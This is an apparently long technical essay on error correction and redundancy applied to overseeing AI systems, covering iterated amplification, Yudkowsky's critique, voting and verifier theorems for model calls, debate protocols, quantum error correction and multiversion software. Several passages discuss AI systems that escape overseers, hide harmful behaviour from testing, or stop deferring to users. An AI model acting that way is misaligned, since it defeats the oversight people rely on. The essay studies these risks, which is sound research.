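A question that has a one in a million chance of being picked has a complexity of about 20 bits, using base-2 logarithms. Half the time, the person thinks of a random question and then picks one of the sub-questions that would arise in answering it. Sub-questions that arise in many contexts are therefore likely to be picked, which makes them simple. For example, "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the Great Depression or one about the Spanish flu.

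If every question has N sub-questions, and the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the sub-question Q′, then µ(Q′) is at least

(µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Suppose N is 16 and 64 different questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits, lead to the same sub-question. By the formula, the sub-question has a complexity of at most 39 bits, so it is simpler than the questions that led to it. If only 16 questions lead to it, the limit is 41 bits and the sub-question may be more complex than the original. When N is 16, each sub-question therefore has to leave out about five bits of information about the question it came from. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

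He also estimated how simple the pieces would have to be. A person who tries one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, can try about 200,000 a year, so ten people can try two million. Deliberately choosing suspicious questions might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random ones. He concluded that a team could find out whether 100 million random questions contain an attack, and he would be surprised if they found one that worked on a careful overseer. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he did not know where in between attacks would appear.

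Those two numbers correspond to about 27 bits and 100 bits. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word messages and 10³² eight-word messages. Sensible questions are much more likely than random strings of words, so the pieces could be longer than two or eight words, but they would still have to be short and common.

A search that found nothing would also leave some doubt, because a question with a one in 100 million chance of coming up has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million draws. The estimates are for a thoughtful human, but after the first distillation, copies of a model answer the pieces. Short inputs that would not trouble a person may still fool a model.

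Some human skills can't be split into smaller tasks. Wei Dai, a critic of the programme, gave the example of translation. Translators learn from years of examples and can't explain most of what they know, so the only way to use their skill is to show them the sentence. In meta-execution no translator sees the whole sentence, and the translation gets worse. Christiano expects that after enough rounds of splitting, the agent will know no French and will only be able to recommend a dictionary.

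Christiano accepts this loss. In effect, the scheme replaces the human overseer with one who can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this limited overseer could still reason their way to arbitrarily good answers, and that the group could learn to use dictionaries, experts and other outside sources when it lacks knowledge. But outside sources can contain attacks, so the group would have to weigh the risk of consulting each one. One critic concluded that the method could be either safe or as capable as the best alternatives, but not both, depending on how finely it splits the questions. Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular training methods, such as reinforcement learning, and that learning from people who might go wrong was a separate problem.

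### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Even if no attack can compromise any single copy, the group may still be vulnerable. Another commenter noted that a system of simple steps with memory can often run any program. In computer security, attackers exploit this by chaining together harmless fragments of code that a program already contains. A malicious question could similarly lead a group to carry out a harmful computation, even though each copy sees only an innocent step. Showing each copy less of the question then leaves fewer copies able to notice the attack.

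Christiano raised a similar concern that doesn't involve an attacker. A group might ask "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question seems reasonable, but together they can create a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values and no longer defers to the user. He thought an existing person might avoid this by being paranoid, but that a reliable solution requires a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

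In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a critique by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky compares an amplified group to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The whole system can understand things that the person inside doesn't, so the person's wishes have no influence on the conversation. Good people who each carry out one step of a computation they don't understand may likewise be unable to steer it towards good ends.

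His test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a neural network training method that requires calculus. He asks how agents could invent it together if each one starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stops running. Either they never manage it, or they operate a larger program they don't understand, which does the real thinking, and their good intentions don't carry over to it.

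The threshold theorems do not address the objection that an amplified group could be unsafe even without faults. They guarantee that a redundant circuit computes what the original circuit would have computed with perfect gates, and they assume that the designer wanted that result. If the group's faultless behavior is unsafe, error correction will make the group produce that behavior more reliably.

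Christiano agrees that good agents can run a harmful computation, but argues that systems become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures. He plans to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. He thinks the disagreement is about how much thinking people can break into small, understandable steps, and proposes to settle it by experiment.

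Yudkowsky's other main objection concerns distillation. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, which he considers the most interesting idea in the proposal, but an imperfect imitation may not be. He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also manipulates a computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Testing can easily confirm that the program solves the puzzle, but not that it does nothing else. He thinks an imitation that is merely a bit less intelligent than the original is probably still safe. But if we know only that people can't tell the two apart, the imitation could contain any harmful behaviour that people can't detect.

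He also estimated how hard such behaviour would be to find by sampling. Suppose a group exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest imitator has a one in a million chance of replacing each of a billion vulnerable messages with a harmful one. This gives about 1,000 harmful messages per run, or one message in a trillion. That fault rate is far below any threshold in this literature, but the faults occur exactly where they do damage. Yudkowsky calculated that the trainers would need about seven million comparisons with real people, each thinking for a day, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the imitator. Christiano's best guess was that a small fixed number of samples per dishonest imitator would be enough under plausible assumptions, but he gave no method in his reply.

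Christiano expects the imitations to make mistakes "all over the place" and wants a system in which mistakes make the model less competent but don't make it work against its overseer. This would depend on a stronger overseer who can see how the model reached its answer, and on training methods that prevent rare disasters. He says he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible. Voting would do less in this system than error correction does in a computer, because oversight has to remove the faults that all copies share before a vote can deal with the rest.

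The computation needed for redundancy is another constraint. Christiano told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach uncompetitive, and two nested votes of three already take nine agents. If distillation works well, answering users' questions doesn't require this extra computation, but producing the training answers still does.

### Irving's case for optimism

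Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, applies the threshold theorems to machine thought in the essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?*. People make mistakes at many levels, from skipping a word to writing a program based on a false assumption. Irving argues that an AI with deeper chains of thought would not make even stranger ones. Once a system corrects its errors well enough to get below the threshold, a moderate amount of extra work almost eliminates them. People correct themselves too unevenly to reach the threshold, but an AI that designs itself could reach it and then avoid errors at will.

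His example is a transistor that fails 10% of the time and a small correction circuit that reduces this to 1% and then 0.1%. This is optimistic for general computation, because a 10% failure rate is almost ten times what von Neumann's multiplexing can tolerate, though it is below the limit of one in six for formulas built from three-input gates.

Irving himself offers two caveats. One is that "error" is vague when applied to thought, and that defining it in general would be as hard as formally specifying AI. He replies that recognising a mistake is often much easier than having the right idea, and he appeals to P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Error correction can work where checking is easy.

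That is a good argument for mathematical proofs and for programs with complete tests. It is weaker for plans, because a flaw can be very hard to find even if it is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. In Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program, for example, anyone could confirm the phone signal if they knew to look for it, but a reviewer has to rule out every possible hidden function to approve the program.

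His other caveat is that creative thought depends on loose associations, which strict error correction might suppress. A long chain of thought decays into noise if it has too many errors, but a system that makes too few drops interesting ideas before exploring them. Irving therefore expects the best error rate for thinking to be close to the threshold. When a decision is important, the system can recheck its reasoning more rigorously and remove the remaining errors, as a mathematician does when turning a conjecture into a proof.

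For iterated amplification, this suggests letting copies explore freely and saving resource-intensive checks for answers that will affect many others. The plan still needs a way to identify those answers, which would be hard in the network-defence task. Working near the threshold also requires a lot of redundancy, as Pippenger's and the quantum results show.

Irving's optimism also depends on correction that pushes towards the truth. He observes that some human mistakes go through "positive error correction", which reinforces them so that they last for years or decades. A vote among copies that share a misconception would also reinforce it.

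## Recent theorems on chains and trees of model calls

Since 2025, researchers have proved several theorems about systems whose components are language models instead of gates or qubits. Some are chains, in which each call starts from the result of the previous one. Others are trees, in which some calls combine the results of other calls. Most of the mathematics is familiar, but the assumptions are about model calls, so researchers can test them on real models.

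### Voting at every step

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers a chain of n steps. At each step, the system calls the model several times and keeps the most common answer. The result depends on the margin γ, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, γ is 0.2.

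Suppose that repeated calls are independent, that the margin is at least γ at every step, and that each step has at most A possible wrong answers. The whole chain then fails with probability at most δ if the number of calls per step is a large enough constant times

log(An/δ) / γ².

Without any feedback about correctness, no method can do much better in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a family of tasks in which every step is a choice between two branches, and the branches after a wrong turn look just like those after a right one. Any method that samples only at its current position and cannot go back needs, on average, at least

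(n / 4γ²) · log(n / 8δ)

calls. With a margin of 0.2 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 59 calls per step for a chain of 1,000 steps and about 102 for a chain of a million. Length is therefore cheap, as it was for von Neumann's bundles, but a small margin is expensive, because halving it quadruples the number of calls. MAKER, a system that samples each step until one answer is far enough ahead, relies on the same kind of margin.

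The margin has to be positive at every step, which an average error rate can't show. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with numbers of up to 16 digits. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. At that rate, 44.8% of chains should succeed without voting or checking, and 51 out of 100 did. But when they sampled the same steps repeatedly, the error rate varied so sharply between steps that a single rate did not fit the data, and this uneven difficulty makes voting unreliable.

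*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) is another voting design, but it treats model errors as crash faults, in which a computer stops responding. It therefore uses 2f + 1 copies to tolerate f faults, instead of the 3f + 1 needed when faulty copies can act maliciously. Unlike crashed computers, mistaken models still vote, and several can vote for the same wrong answer, so f may be much larger than the designer expects.

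### Checking answers instead of counting them

A system that can check its work needs far fewer calls. If a perfect checker tests each step, the model only has to retry the steps it gets wrong, which at a 4.9% error rate means about 1.05 attempts per step. The system can also check once every k steps and return to the last checkpoint if it finds an error. A longer interval means fewer checks but more steps to redo after an error. Zhao and colleagues show that if a check is equivalent to c model calls and errors are independent with a small rate ε per step, the most efficient interval is about √(c/ε) steps. For a check equivalent to one call, their exact formula gives an interval of four steps for GPT-6 Astra, which was also the most efficient interval in their test.

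They then ran 100 new chains with a check every four steps. Only one chain failed, and the chains used the equivalent of about 25 model calls on average for 16 steps. However, the checker was an ordinary program that computed the right answer to each segment from the formula, and most tasks that need iterated amplification have no such program.

A second experiment used a model as the checker. The researchers linked 16 maths problems into a chain, so that each problem depended on an earlier answer. GPT-6 Astra got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains when it did the whole chain in one call, and in all 70 when it worked step by step with a verifier. The difference is small, and the two methods also differed in what the model saw at each step, but the result suggests that splitting a task can help even when the model can usually do it in one call.

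*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a formula for imperfect verifiers. Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α. By Bayes' rule, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the likelihood ratio Λ = β/α.

For example, suppose a model is right half the time, and five verifiers each accept every right answer and one third of the wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 3. If the model produces 243 right answers and 243 wrong ones, the first verifier leaves 81 wrong answers, and the next four leave 27, 9, 3 and then 1. The odds are then 243 to 1, so an answer that passes all five checks is right 99.6% of the time.

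This calculation assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every verifier accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, and that each independently accepts about 26% of the others. Each verifier still accepts a third of wrong answers, so its ratio is still 3. But about 24 of the 243 wrong answers now pass every check, and the odds after five checks are 9.9 to 1. Extra verifiers can never raise the odds above 10 to 1. If all five verifiers always give the same verdict, the odds are 3 to 1, as with a single verifier.

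The critical ratio in Aksu's theorem is 1, where a verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often and so provides no information. Any ratio above 1 is enough for arbitrarily high reliability, and a ratio below 1 also works if the system reverses the verdicts. This is far more lenient than von Neumann's threshold of 1/6, but mostly because the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of verifiers with independent errors. Aksu also proves that combining verifiers that all rely on the same evidence cannot do better than an ideal judge of that evidence.

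The model also has to try again when a verifier rejects a right answer. Zhao and colleagues derive the same odds formula and calculate how many attempts each step needs. If each verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, making the chain 1,000 times longer roughly doubles that number.

Aksu also applies the formula to trees. In one example, each question has three sub-questions, the model answers the bottom questions correctly 55% of the time, and the step that combines answers works 90% of the time. Without checks, the answer is right 15% of the time after one level and 0.3% of the time after two. With verifiers of ratio 4, seven at each of the tree's 121 nodes are enough for a four-level tree to be right 99% of the time. By the same formula, a tree with a trillion nodes would need 24 verifiers per node. That is a modest number of calls, but finding 24 verifiers that never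 share a blind spot would be very hard. The calculation also assumes that a node's answer is right 55% of the time before checks, however hard its question is.

### Proposing a right answer and recognising it

A system that picks the best of several attempts can fail because none of them is right or because it picks a wrong one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* treats these failures separately. At each step, a model proposes k possible actions, critics reject some of them, and a comparator compares the rest in pairs, with r votes per pair.

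If a comparator prefers the sound action to the unsound one with probability at least ½ + σ, and there are no critics, the chance of failing at a step is at most

(chance that no proposal is sound) + k² · e^(−2rσ²).

With eight proposals and σ = 0.2, about 110 votes per pair reduce the second term to 1%. The bound is conservative, so fewer votes may be enough in practice.

The steps may depend on one another in any way, but the repeated votes on a pair must be independent, and σ must be positive for every pair of one sound and one unsound action.

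More proposals cannot make up for a comparator that has no useful information. Suppose 99 of 100 possible actions are sound. Nearly every proposal is then sound, but if nothing indicates which action is unsound, a selector still cannot tell it from the others. More proposals also cannot help on questions where the model has no chance of proposing a sound action.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks with hidden tests. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of them. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks. The selection procedure solved 76.4%, capturing 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. Of the tasks it still failed, 89% had no correct attempt to choose from. Increasing the number of attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt only slightly, to 79.2%.

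Repeated voting helped less than the formula suggests. Going from one vote per pair to three raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5% to 76.2%, and further judging added little. This may be because the comparator makes the same mistake each time it sees certain pairs. Giving the comparator better information, in this case access to the code repository, helped more. On attempts by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, it raised the comparator's edge, σ, from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%.

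These experiments mostly test the choice of a final answer. They provide little evidence that the procedure works over many dependent steps, which is the case that matters most for amplification.

### Findings that never reach the top

A tree of agents can also lose information without any agent making a false statement. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), another single-author preprint, considers N findings that start at the bottom of a tree. Each agent above them reads b items and writes a summary, and each item appears in the summary with probability C·b^(−a), where C and a are constants.

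With k levels of summarising, b^k = N. A finding has to survive all k summaries, which it does with probability C^k·N^(−a), so the expected number that reach the top is

C^k · N^(1−a).

Splitting the work into smaller groups makes each summary more complete, but the extra summaries exactly cancel this benefit. Each extra level also multiplies the result by C, which is at most 1. A single agent that reads everything therefore keeps the most findings.

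He estimated the constants from records of AI agents. In 600 research sessions, a was about 0.34. C was about 0.57, because when a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57% of the time. A separate set of records suggested that agents misunderstand about one in 16 of the instructions they receive from other agents. Together, the last two figures imply that each added level keeps only about 54% of the findings that would otherwise reach the top. With 100 findings, about 12 reach the top of a one-level tree, six the top of a two-level tree and three the top of a three-level tree.

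I would not rely on these numbers for amplification, some of which may reflect good judgement.

An agent may ignore a search result because it is irrelevant, whereas a colleague reports a finding only after judging it worth reporting. The algebra is sound, but the real losses between levels could be much smaller.

Depth has one advantage in He's model. In a two-level tree with 100 findings, the top agent reads ten summaries instead of 100 items, so there are fewer chances for a bad item to corrupt the one context that lasts for the whole task. Weighing this against the lost findings, He calculates that two or three levels are usually best.

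He's tree has no redundancy, so nothing can restore a lost finding. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies networks that can fill in missing results. It uses the mathematics of the low-density parity-check codes in Taylor's memories. Each agent judges one small claim, such as that a step in a proof is valid, and verifiers test small groups of claims together. If a group passes its test, every step in it is valid. If it fails and all the steps but one are known to be valid, the remaining step must be flawed. Each result may settle further claims in the next round.

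Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that such networks have a recovery threshold, which depends separately on how often agents abstain, verifiers return no verdict and messages get lost. The result closely resembles the classical theorems, but it assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct. The theory doesn't cover confident mistakes or correlated failures, so it suits proof checkers better than model copies that judge a transit plan.

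### Oversight in levels

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a process in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They treat each level as a contest between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the AI that tries to escape oversight. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. If their ratings in the contest are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

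1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has to win at every level, so the overall chance of success is the product of these probabilities.

To estimate the ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another. They then calculated the chance of success when the final AI is 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of levels for each game:

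| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Even the figure for Debate is not reassuring, since a judge who guesses is right half the time.

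Adding levels shrinks the gap at each one but adds contests that the Guard has to win. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched. With a total gap of 400 points, a single level succeeds 9.1% of the time. If the gap is split into two levels of 200 points, each level succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 5.8% of the time. With very many levels, each contest is close to a coin toss, and the chance of winning them all approaches zero.

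Now suppose the game gives the Guard an 800-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. One level succeeds 90.9% of the time, two levels 94.0%, three levels 93.8% and ten levels 88.2%. Two levels are best, and no number of levels can bring the failure rate below 6%.

A threshold theorem relies on redundancy in each part of the computation, which this model lacks. Each extra level adds another place to fail, and nothing corrects a failure, since a Houdini that wins becomes the next overseer. Several Guards at each level might produce a threshold if their mistakes were independent, but Engels and colleagues did not model this.

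Their percentages are rough because the researchers prompted models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, the backdoors were often obvious to humans, and the calculation treats the levels as independent. The need to win every contest is a problem for any scheme in which each overseer vouches for the next.

### Debates about parts of an argument

In a debate, two AIs argue about a claim and a human judges the result. Recursive debates split the claim into smaller ones until a human can judge one directly. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false part, even if both debaters know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

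*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to make this trick less useful. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice must then choose one subclaim and argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it herself, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

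Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's beats her on average. An honest Alice beats any Bob, but only if she can split her claim into subclaims that she can solve and that form a stable argument.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires all 100 of its subclaims to be true, and each has a probability of 99%. If the subclaims are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%. If they may not be, it could be anywhere from 0% to 99%, depending on how their errors overlap. If the conclusion requires only that any 60 of the 100 subclaims be true, its probability is at least 97% however the errors overlap. An amplified answer that depends on every sub-answer is unstable in the same way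 as the first argument, and redundancy makes it more stable by letting it tolerate some wrong sub-answers.

If every practical way of splitting a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because Bob's guarantee does not require stability. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, using probabilities conditional on other subclaims. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits the effect of changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

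One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, points out that this requires the evidence to be independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the debate protocol cannot verify independence by consulting its human judge. The post's author says that no specialist has checked the rest of the analysis.

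*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other alignment researchers. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, praised the formal work in a comment but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split questions recursively. That seems right, because the theorem shows what a stable argument would make possible but not how often hard questions have one.

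## Experiments on quantum processors and independently written software

Engineers tested the assumptions behind redundancy in quantum processors and ordinary software before anyone tested them in language models. In both cases redundancy helped, but less than it would have if the parts had failed independently.

### A quantum memory below threshold

If a machine is below threshold, its errors become rarer as its code gets larger. Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) tested this in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, using the surface code, which arranges qubits on a flat grid so that each check involves only neighbours. They stored one encoded qubit in codes of distance 3, 5 and 7, which can correct one, two and three errors. Each increase in distance cut the error rate per cycle of checks by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 physical qubits, had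 an error rate of 0.143% per cycle, and preserved its data 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit did.

In theory, the error rate of a distance-d code is proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. A factor of 2.14 therefore means that the processor's error rate was a little under half the threshold. Redundancy is still expensive at that level. The team estimated that reaching one error per million cycles would take a distance of 27 and 1,457 physical qubits, but also that halving the physical error rate would make the same code about 10,000 times more reliable.

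Other processors have since produced similar or better results. Geo.tv's *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025) describes a Chinese chip whose errors also fell as distance increased, up to distance 7. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used trapped ions and a related code. Each increase in distance made errors about 12 times rarer, and at distance 7 the error rate was about five in a million per round.

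Google also reduced its own distance-7 error rate to 0.077%. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), Google researchers trained an AI program to adjust more than a thousand control settings and rewarded it when the checks reported fewer errors. The program could have earned this reward by making the checks less sensitive, so the researchers also measured how often the stored data were wrong, and that rate had fallen too.

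### Bursts that hit many qubits at once

The 2024 team looked for rarer failures using a repetition code, which corrects only one of the two kinds of flip. This code is useless for quantum algorithms, but it reaches very low error rates with few qubits. The team ran codes of up to distance 29 for 20 billion cycles, or about five and a half hours. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two made errors 8.4 times rarer. The improvement slowed beyond distance 15, and the error rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. If the earlier pace had continued, going from distance 15 to 29 would have made errors about three million times rarer.

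Six bursts of errors caused the failures at the highest distances. About once an hour, errors became much more common across roughly 30 neighbouring qubits, and the disturbance took around 400 microseconds to die down. A distance-29 code has 57 qubits and can correct 14 errors, so a burst can overwhelm it. The six bursts together lasted about 2,000 of the 20 billion cycles and hardly changed the average fault rate. Nobody could have predicted the floor in the logical error rate from that average, or from the smaller codes, whose behaviour matched the theory for ordinary faults.

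Google had already removed a higher error floor. In *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022), a distance-25 repetition code made 1.7 errors per million cycles, and the researchers attributed many of them to a high-energy impact. Such impacts happened about once every ten seconds. When ionising radiation hits the chip, vibrations spread through it and break pairs of electrons in the superconducting metal into quasiparticles, which can drain energy from many qubits for tens of milliseconds. Engineers redesigned the qubits with an energy barrier that most quasiparticles cannot cross, and the floor fell roughly ten-thousandfold. Adding qubits could not have lowered the floor this much, because the same impact would have hit them too.

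The cause of the remaining bursts was unknown in 2024. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, traced them to radiation as well. Quasiparticles that cannot cross the barrier still shift the frequencies of nearby qubits for about a millisecond, which causes phase errors. The researchers ran a repetition code on some qubits while monitoring others beside them, and the bursts in the two groups coincided. They then changed the code's control pulses so that most of the unwanted phase cancelled out, which shortened the bursts in the code to about 10 microseconds, or roughly ten cycles. They call the frequency shifts a plausible explanation for the floor, but they did not repeat the long run to see whether the floor had fallen.

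The problem extends beyond Google's chips. *Qubit error bursts in superconducting quantum processors of Quantum Inspire* (2026) describes bursts, also consistent with radiation, on two smaller processors. In *A digitally controlled silicon quantum processing unit* (2026), a distance-5 repetition code on a different type of qubit showed fluctuations in its error rate that the researchers could not explain. The trapped-ion results look better, because Lavasani and colleagues found that check results were correlated only within a round and between neighbouring rounds. But their distance-7 figure comes from three failures in 580,000 rounds. A burst as rare as Google's, which happened once in three billion rounds, would almost certainly not have appeared in that many rounds.

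A device can be well below threshold for ordinary faults and still be limited by common-cause faults. Similarly, a rare shared failure in a panel of model copies could go unnoticed until someone tested larger panels for much longer. Google's remedy was to find the physical cause and weaken it. For model copies, this would mean changing whatever they share, such as their training data.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

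Copying a program gives no protection against its bugs, because every copy has them. Engineers therefore proposed multiversion programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among their outputs determines the result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

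Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence task. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same bugs from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

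Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independence would predict about 126 inputs on which two or more failed together. There were 1,255:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

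The difference between the observed and expected counts is largest for bigger groups of programs failing on the same input. If the programs failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which three or more fail would be less than one, but there were 704.

Voting would still have reduced failures about 19-fold. By these counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs fails on about 37 inputs in a million, while a single program fails on about 700. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on only about one input in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it unfair to read such experiments as evidence against diverse software, and note that Airbus flight-control systems built this way had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. However, engineers cannot multiply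 the failure rates of two versions to get the failure rate of the pair.

Some of the programmers made the same mistake. For example, the specification required them to compare angles at limited precision, but some compared the cosines instead, which can give a different result after rounding. Others made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual arrangements of points. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson concluded that small changes in working conditions, such as using different programming languages, would not have prevented many of the joint failures.

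Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of multiversion programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment's programmers were inexperienced, that its programs needed more testing, and that its teams had not followed the strict development rules the technique requires. Knight and Leveson replied that their critics' own experiments had also used students, and that they had never claimed multiversion programming was useless, only that designers should not assume independence.

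The criticism is a good reason not to apply the tenfold excess of joint failures to other software, since more careful teams might share fewer bugs. But it does not justify assuming independence by default. Littlewood and Rushby cite later work that also found dependent failures, and copies of a model have far more in common than these students did.

### Failure rates too low to test

Software that controls an aircraft or a reactor may need a probability of failure between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no practical amount of testing can establish a probability this low. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the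 first failure would still take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the drop in the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, five rounds of repair cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test inputs, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed. For five other programs, the estimates ranged from 19 to 66 years.

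Redundancy seems to offer a way around this. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, a rate that engineers can measure. If their failures are independent, a majority vote fails about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and nobody had to test for that rate directly.

Without independence, the joint failure rate of the same three versions could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour, according to Butler and Finelli. Their upper figure counts every failure of a single version, but a vote fails only when at least two versions fail. The real maximum is therefore about 0.5%, which is still 500,000 times the rate under independence.

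Testing the independence assumption does not help either. If any two versions fail together, the vote fails, so each pair must fail together no more often than the whole system is allowed to fail. Confirming this for a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate. Knight and Leveson needed only a million runs because they were detecting a large dependence, which is far easier than ruling out a tiny one.

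The same reasoning applies to a long chain of model calls. If a panel of copies made no mistakes in 300 million tests, the trainers could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 10⁻⁸, the limit for a million-step process with a 1% chance of failure. Model calls are fast and can run in parallel, so running that many tests may be possible. Determining whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli mention in passing, is the greater difficulty. Nobody could do that for 300 million questions about transit systems. The test questions would also have to resemble the ones the system later faces, including any that an attacker chooses.

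### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby propose a design for which engineers can justify multiplying two probabilities. It grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of bugs. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and engineers could at least argue that its design contained no faults.

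Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel has any design fault. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the probability that both channels fail on a random demand is at most

p_A × p_B.

If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, for instance, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel, meaning one with a fault, fails whenever the complex channel does. The system can then fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect doesn't vary between demands, so a failure of the complex channel on one demand gives no information about it. If both channels were complex, a failure of one would suggest that the demand is hard and that the other is likely to fail too.

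This also makes testing manageable. About 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that p_A is below one in 1,000. The evidence for p_B comes mainly from a formal specification and a proof that the channel meets it. Littlewood and Rushby interpret p_B as the share of faulty designs among those that similar engineering methods might have produced for the same problem.

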